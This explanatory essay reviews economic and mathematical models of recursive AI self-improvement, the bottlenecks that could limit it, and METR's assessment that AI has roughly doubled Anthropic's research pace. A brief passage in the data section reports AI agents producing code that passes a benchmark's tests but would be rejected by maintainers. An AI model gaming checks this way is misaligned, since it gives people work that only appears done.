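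Luck is another reason for caution. In Li and colleagues' version of the model, improvements arrive at random moments, so the model gives a range of dates instead of a single date. The condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If each improvement raises A by 1%, the model reaches infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each improvement doubles A, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. A field that depends on a few big breakthroughs is therefore much harder to predict than one that advances in thousands of small steps.

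Uncertainty about r matters even more. Li and colleagues take one published range for r and assume a simple probability distribution that fits it. When r is above 1, the median time to reach infinity is 17.3 months, but 15% of those cases take more than five years because r is only just above 1 and the acceleration is barely noticeable at first. They present all these figures as illustrations of their mathematics, not forecasts.

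### Several loops at once

Full automation makes the equation simple, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration and might not be necessary for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops from A back to the speed at which A improves add up to more than 1.

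The growth equation has two such loops. In one, existing software directly makes further improvements easier or harder to find, with strength 1−β. In the other, better software supplies more research labour, with strength λ. The two strengths add up to 1+λ−β, the exponent from before.

If people still do part of the research, a 1% gain in A raises effective research labour by only s%, where s is less than 1. The second loop then has a strength of sλ, and progress accelerates only if s times r is above 1. With the r from Chan and colleagues' example, s would have to be above 0.72. Progress could therefore accelerate in a partly automated laboratory, but if r were 0.9 it would not accelerate even in a fully automated one. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion.

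The feedback loops can also weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up one of two steps in training a model but not the other. The first step takes less and less time until the second accounts for nearly all of the total, and speeding up the first any further hardly matters. Gains are also limited for code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, because research can at most double its efficiency. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates, but only for a while.

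Money can add further loops. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies the same idea to the whole economy: growth models in Jones's family generally become explosive once people can reinvest output to get more labour, as they could by buying AI workers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such economic loops with loops between fields of research, in which progress in one field makes research in another more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and just 5% of the work elsewhere is automated.

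A loop can also run through several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this by comparing how much each improvement raises research productivity with how much harder it makes further improvement. In the model, a group of companies can pass the threshold for runaway growth together when none would pass it alone, because advances at one company improve the tools at others, and their advances improve its tools in turn. Measuring only one company's loop could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

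### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In the growth equation, any acceleration that lasts leads to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation, which makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of A. He replaces the power with any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

To find out how long A takes to reach a given level, imagine it climbing in tiny steps. Each step takes a time equal to its size divided by the current speed, f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting level, A₀, to infinity gives

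t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*, provided f(A) stays above zero as A grows. If the total is infinite, A is finite at every date, however fast it grows. For the growth equation with λ larger than β, the total is finite and gives the date of 19 months.

Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A · log A. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises too slowly for A to reach infinity in a finite time. If A starts at 10 and log is the natural logarithm, A is about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three.

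Such an equation could describe AI research if researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution grew slightly with the size of the research community. If A researchers each contribute in proportion to log A, their combined contribution is proportional to A · log A. Ord notes that Kurzweil, despite his association with the singularity, preferred this equation because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

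Still, equations like this one occupy a very narrow range. If f(A) is A^1.001, A reaches infinity in finite time, and if ideas got only slightly harder to find, growth could fall below that range. On its own, this correction would change the standard model very little. Ord's second correction is much more damaging, because it concerns a feature of every real loop.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

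Each turn of the feedback loop takes time, because somebody (or some AI) has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test the system and put it to work. The time one full turn takes is the generation time. The growth equation leaves out this delay, so in the equation better software immediately enlarges the workforce, and the larger workforce is immediately making the next improvement.

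Suppose each generation takes a fixed time, and let A_n be the system's ability after n generations. Each generation adds an amount that depends on the ability already reached, so A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n). No function f can produce a singularity here, because only a finite number of generations have passed by any given date, and each added a finite amount. For example, let f(A) = A² and start at 2. The continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after half a unit of time. The version with generations grows faster at each step but stays finite, going from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after four generations.

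A singularity is possible only if successive generations shorten fast enough that their total time stays finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the time per generation approaches zero, but the total still grows without limit. The first thousand generations take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4 years. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's toy model, infinitely many fit into two years.

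Ord proves that a loop like this reaches a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and A eventually passes every level. The second condition is easy to meet, because the gains can even get smaller from one generation to the next, as long as they don't shrink too fast. But even enormous gains can't produce a singularity if the generation times shrink too slowly. Doubling time is therefore a misleading sign. If each generation takes three months and multiplies A by more than the last one did, the doubling time falls towards zero, but there's no singularity.

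Ord thinks AI might shorten the generation time substantially, but is very unlikely to bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A system could rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but if the model stayed the same, he expects the gains would soon run out. Better training methods can shorten training, but they probably can't keep shortening it forever. He therefore thinks an accelerating loop would normally produce super-exponential growth without a singularity.

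Ord also sketches what a lower limit on generation time would do. Suppose each generation improves A by 50%, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no limit, A would reach infinity after ten years. If generations can't get shorter than one month, growth accelerates for about nine years, then settles into a new exponential in which A rises about 130-fold every year. In his outline, growth begins as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, becomes an exponential at machine speed and finally levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

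### Any fixed delay removes the singularity

Li and colleagues put a delay directly into the growth equation. They suppose that an improvement takes a fixed time D to reach the research workforce, because developers have to train and deploy the new system first. The workforce at time t therefore depends on how good the software was at time t−D, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now:

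dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · [k · A(t−D)]^λ

They prove that A then stays finite at every date, however large r is and however short the delay. Suppose the delay is three months. During the first three months, the research workforce depends only on software that existed before the start, so its size is finite and it can make only finite progress. The workforce of the next three months depends on what the first three produced, so it is finite too, and the same reasoning applies to every later three-month period.

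If r is above 1, growth still accelerates enormously, because in the long run log A is multiplied by r in every period of length D. With an r of 1.386 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. Log A is roughly proportional to the number of digits in A, so a 20-digit number becomes a 40-digit number in about half a year. With a delay of one month, the doubling would take about 2.1 months.

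Burtsev independently reached the same speed limit. When the parameters for returns and growing difficulty are constant, his equation matches Li and colleagues', and r is the ratio that must exceed 1 in his model. In his analysis, extra money, people or compute can speed up progress, but they can't make the feedback grow faster than a limit set by r and the delay. To raise that limit, developers would have to shorten the loop or get more out of each turn of it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for post-training on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

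As Li and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't cover a system with a second feedback loop that works instantly. For example, a company might wait three months for each new model while its current model improves its own tools within minutes. Even minutes are a delay, so no real loop is instantaneous. But a delay of minutes would allow far faster growth than a delay of months, if such a short loop could keep going. Ord's doubts about fast loops are the best reason to think it couldn't, but they rest on judgement rather than proof.

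### Losing the singularity doesn't make growth slow

A capability explosion, in which years of progress happen in months, does not require a singularity. In the simplest case, which Ord describes, AI makes research ten times as fast and then speeds it up no further. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress. The growth curve would have the same shape as before, but the danger of moving too fast for society would be much the same as in a brief acceleration. So even if a singularity is unlikely, it does not follow that AI progress will be manageable.

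Differing definitions of "intelligence explosion" make the mistake easier. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, so any fixed delay in the model of Li and colleagues would rule out an explosion. Chan and colleagues require only years of progress in months, so a fixed delay wouldn't rule one out under their definition.

A delay still affects the timing. The 6.4-month figure applies only in the long run, and growth accelerates more gently before then because the first improved systems take three months to start work. In a step-by-step solution of the delayed equation, using Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β and the same initial growth rate, progress takes roughly three to four years to become ten times as fast, depending on how fast A was growing beforehand. Without the delay, it takes about a year and a half or slightly less.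 A three-month delay therefore gives people considerably more time to prepare, but it doesn't prevent the explosion.

### A model of efficiency isn't yet a model of intelligence

It isn't obvious what A should measure in these equations. E = kA is easiest to justify when A is the efficiency with which AI systems run, since doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies. But then the equation describes a growing number of equally intelligent researchers. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion this way. He suggests treating the efficiency model as a rough lower bound, because the same AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought faster progress.

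That's a reasonable lower bound on the growth of research, but a much weaker guide to what the resulting systems could do outside research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. If better algorithms improve the broad abilities less and less, for instance because there isn't enough data on practical work, AI research could accelerate while everything else advances at an ordinary pace.

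The scale also matters. As with chess ratings, the same progress can be exponential on one scale and a straight line on another. A singularity depends less on the scale, because log A becomes infinite whenever A does. But one measure of ability can become infinite without every other measure doing so. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure, is the length of task that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. Ord warns that it behaves much like the average time between mistakes, so it could become infinite while a system remained poor at kinds of task outside the test. Unlimited computing efficiency wouldn't guarantee general ability either, since a system might still do badly at work whose results no program can check.

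## What could slow or stop the loop?

The growth equation includes only one of the brakes that Chan and colleagues name, the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers have tried to measure some of these brakes, mostly with poor data. They have modeled the rest but hardly measured them.

### Do ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply?

Thorstad takes his figure of an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They also found declines in other fields, such as agriculture and drug development.

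Such figures are compatible with a high r, even though they sound like evidence against an explosion. The number of transistors on the best chips doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If productivity fell eighteen-fold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have grown eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore sustained about five doublings of output, which makes r about 5. Chip progress didn't become explosive because better chips did little to enlarge the workforce that designed the next ones. The r for researchers alone would be lower because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's team measured effort in money, which pays for equipment as well as people.

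Chan and colleagues based their worked example on estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of the research organisation Epoch AI. The basic method is to compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train each year, while the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2. Ho and Whitfill approximated the number of researchers by counting the different authors who had published in a field.

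The central estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn from rewards) lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all high enough for acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for language models and 1.07 to 3.21 for reinforcement learning, so the first two include values at which progress would fade.

The estimates may also be too high because compute was growing quickly throughout the period. Researchers can't observe software progress directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. But some software ideas help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining methods raised efficiency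 about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software quality and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better software adds no capability unless training compute also grows. A researcher who watched both rise together would credit software with progress that it could not have produced alone. The resulting estimate of r would be too high for a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

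Other errors tend to make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out progress from post-training and better scaffolds. They also don't account for the possibility that a more capable researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Using author counts to measure research effort could distort r in either direction, depending on whether neighbouring fields that contributed ideas grew faster or slower than the field itself.

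Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using figures from inside the companies. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, while staff grew about 2.3-fold and research compute about 3.7-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, and staff and compute grow together, r is slightly less than 1. If only the number of researchers grows, as it would in a software-driven explosion, the effective value is about a third of that. So whether r is well above 1 or far below it depends largely on how much of past progress came from increased compute.

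### Can more thought replace more experiments?

If a laboratory gained a million researchers but no new chips, they might all end up waiting to run experiments. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, which economists write as σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of compute to staff when the relative price of the two changes by 1%.

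If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into the growth equation. In place of research labour they use a combination of research compute, K, and labour, L:

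F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The number γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. With AI doing the research on a fixed stock of chips, the condition for runaway growth depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | What runaway growth requires |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−γ) × r above 1 |
| σ below 1 | ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

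In the middle row, r must exceed 3 if compute has a weight of two-thirds. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the bottom row implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On this evidence σ is 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

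But the companies' models also grew much larger, and useful experiments may have had to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of the left and right shoes. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

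The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year. If it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, which in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

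One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. This works if useful experiments stay the same size, but not if they have to be nearly as large as the latest model. The company will use its more efficient software to train a better model on the same chips, so a near-frontier experiment will take up as many chips as before.

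Another reply is that researchers can already use small training runs to predict how large ones will turn out. If runs at a thousandth of frontier size were informative enough, a company could do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for runaway growth, because the predictions would have to keep getting better. Small runs may also miss the most important improvements. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) describes work by his team at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found roughly that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

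A better reply, at least to the version of the argument about raw compute, is historical. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, yet neither compute nor the number of researchers has become a hard limit. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have. The reply is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, since their number may have changed much less.

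Even if σ is below 1, the loop might speed up a great deal before it hits the limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if ρ is −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The table extends the calculation to other values, assuming that compute and labour start out equally important and that the pace of progress is proportional to F.

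| σ | Greatest speed-up on fixed compute | Time for a year's progress at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 times | 17 hours |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 11 days |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 0 | none | 1 year |

A small difference in σ separates an explosion from a mild acceleration, and the available estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.9 from 0.67.

The top speed wouldn't last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. If σ is 0.83, λ and β are both 1, and software quality had been doubling every 4.5 months, unlimited researchers would achieve five doublings, or almost two years of progress at the earlier rate, in about six months. The pace would by then have fallen back to where it started. This short burst would be at the lower edge of what counts as a capability explosion.

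### Data, and answers that a program can check

Language models learned most of what they know from internet text and examples that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, from better filtering of web pages to the expensive examples that developers use in post-training. They also cite earlier work by Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress helps developers get more out of the data they have. If that's right, a shortage is less of a threat. Better filtering looks like a one-time gain, but AI systems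 could help design new practice tasks for a long time.

In mathematics, coding and much of AI research, developers can avoid a good part of the shortage by letting models practise on tasks that a program can check. However, work that passes the check may still not be good enough to use. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports in its research *Notes* (2026) that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests. A loop that trained on those tests would reward the rejected changes too. Liu and colleagues warn that such a gap between the test and the real aim can misdirect repeated self-improvement, and that models without reliable outside feedback sometimes make their answers worse when they try to correct them.

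Some checks also take far more compute than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making finished models run efficiently, where a test takes little compute, than with designing new network architectures, where it takes a lot. Finding out whether a new architecture is better may require a large training run. For ideas like that, automatic checking solves the data problem only by using more compute. Nobody has yet measured how far the skills models learn from checkable tasks carry over to work that no program can grade.

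### Work that only people can do

In Thorstad's bottleneck, the last tenth of the work stays slow, which limits the overall speed-up to ten times. But that share may shrink. If it falls to 5% of the work, the limit rises to 20 times, and at 1% it rises to 100 times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which a 1% rise in the level of technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. If μ is 1, technology has to improve tenfold to cut that share from 10% to 1%. If μ is 0.5, it has to improve a hundredfold. The model treats efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute, separately. A system that takes over new tasks without becoming more efficient leaves the automated workforce the same size, so both kinds of progress matter. The model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments.

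In Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research fields and economic feedback, the same brake doesn't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

In this model, an explosion can happen even if some tasks resist automation. Whether one would happen in reality depends on whether automation advances fast enough, which is disputed. The model's loops through chips and the wider economy are also slower than the software loop, so they make an acceleration over several years more plausible but give less support to a sudden one inside a single laboratory.

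The best evidence so far about which tasks resist automation comes from debugging. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Finding out why an experiment went wrong may therefore remain human work for longer than designing or running one.

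AI could take over most tasks in a laboratory and still speed up its research only slightly, if the remaining tasks were essential and slow. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones shows that the effect of AI on the pace of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A count of automated tasks therefore isn't enough to measure how much faster research has become.

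### Steps that have to wait for one another

The most obvious slow step is the training run, which can take three months or more. Training is a long chain of calculations, each using the result of the one before, so adding chips shortens it only up to a point.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. Developers can keep improving an existing model through post-training, and more efficient methods can reach a given ability with less training. But companies have generally used better methods to train more capable models, and nobody knows how far post-training can go before a new base model becomes necessary.

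Some steps in research also have to follow others, a limit that the growth equation leaves out. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the staff, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, carry them out and test them, usually several times over.

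Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever allows a group to divide up work, do it at the same time and put the results together. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example, and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once is another. The amount of research that counts is whichever is smaller, the research effort available or the amount that this technology can put to use. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the technology improves:

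- If it keeps up with the research effort, the usual result holds, and r decides whether progress explodes.
- If it improves more slowly than the research effort but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate for ever.

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-off increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But he shares Salvaggio's concern that copies of one model are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could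 eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied now.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. But he argues that a high historical r isn't enough to predict one, because there have never been so many researchers that coordinating them was the main limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Such experiments could be fairly cheap, but researchers have barely begun to study the question.

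### How far away are the ceilings?

All the constraints described so far could weaken as technology improves, but the physical limits that must eventually push r below 1 can't. Past progress gives only a minimum for how much is possible before then. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training a small model therefore involved at least that much waste, but we can't tell from this figure how much is left or whether the largest models have as much.

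Compute has nearer limits, because somebody has to pay for the chips, power them and house them. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but spending on them can't outgrow the economy for ever. Local opposition is already a problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents opposed them.

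In theory, a software-driven explosion wouldn't have to wait for new data centres. But if past software progress depended on growing compute, as the evidence on scale suggests, a slowdown in construction would also slow software progress.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these constraints in one test. They ask what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up with no increase in human staff, training compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

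One extra point on the index takes about 15% more training efficiency. Software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. A model that scores one point higher can therefore produce the next point on its own only if it adds at least 15% to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research 15% more productive.

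The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. To meet the threshold, AI would have had to multiply research productivity roughly tenfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and when people work faster, the experiments they are waiting for don't speed up.

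The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But in a wider METR survey of technical workers, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point. Published figures can therefore put the loop anywhere from about a seventh of the necessary strength to slightly above it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain from each point to rise as models become more useful for research, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

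The writer and futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that impressive AI statistics obscure sharply diminishing returns. In his view, companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration in measured progress, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

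Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own rough figures imply that the loop is too weak by a factor of less than two. On their numbers, Naam's shortfall of five to ten times would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That is close to the lower end of METR's survey, so Naam's estimate is reasonable for anyone who distrusts what Anthropic's staff said about themselves. But it is mostly a judgement about how much AI helps researchers, which nobody has measured well.

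His argument about exponential resources is easier to attack, because it depends on the scale used to measure capability. The Epoch index rises by about the same number of points each time compute doubles, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale capability grows roughly as the 6.5th power of compute, which looks like sharply increasing returns. Both scales describe the same models and test results, and neither measures how much more research a better model can do.

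This problem mostly doesn't affect the calculation of the loop's strength. The calculation multiplies the points gained from better software by the research gained from each point, so the choice of scale cancels out. The objection about axes therefore weakens Naam's claim of diminishing returns much more than it weakens his claim that the loop is too weak.

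## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can roughly check the faster pace against public benchmark scores, but most of the evidence about its cause is secret.

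### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out how useful it was to know the date each model became available to most employees. A model can help with research inside the company before its public release, and some models are never released. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

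METR took no payment from Anthropic. It is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), though AI companies give it free access to their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR on the points that matter most. METR kept control of its own conclusions and could say where it had relied on unpublished evidence.

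### How benchmark scores become a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. METR therefore used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the idea behind such an index, which is to place many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale, even if no model has been tested on all of them.

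The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different tests. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model ten points better should score 73%. But a model 40 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.2%, and one 50 points above it 99.3%. At that level, ten more points of capability raise the score by only about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

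That is a problem for the newest models, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR's own tests have the same difficulty. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

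In METR's main analysis, the trend breaks in October 2025, and the newer line rises 1.9 times as fast as the older one. The newer line rises by about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the older one must have risen by about 15. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken nearly two years.

The table shows how the ratio changes with the analysis.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
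|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR allows for this in its overall judgement and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

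METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The slow period before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

Anthropic's figures support an estimate that AI has roughly doubled the speed of its research. In its public report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was making its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. But in the private version, it wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

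All of METR's estimates are above 1, so Anthropic has probably sped up. The size of the speedup is much less certain, and it applies to well-specified tasks with gradable answers. Nobody knows how much of it carries over to messier work.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute, and it is confident that faster growth in that compute, the obvious alternative explanation, didn't cause the acceleration. It is less confident about the rest of its causal analysis.

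METR then had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from other factors, such as hiring and human discoveries. It judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This estimate is subjective, and Anthropic removed the reasons for it from the published text. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

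The 80% refers to the increase in speed, not to the research as a whole. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Human researchers produced some of the largest gains in AI capability. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. Anthropic may also have used more compute for that model.

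A single jump could make a steady trend look like an accelerating one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that, from public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once at Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The scores of later unreleased models make that less plausible because they follow the steeper line. When dprkay redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump therefore probably explains part of METR's figure of 1.9, but not all of it.

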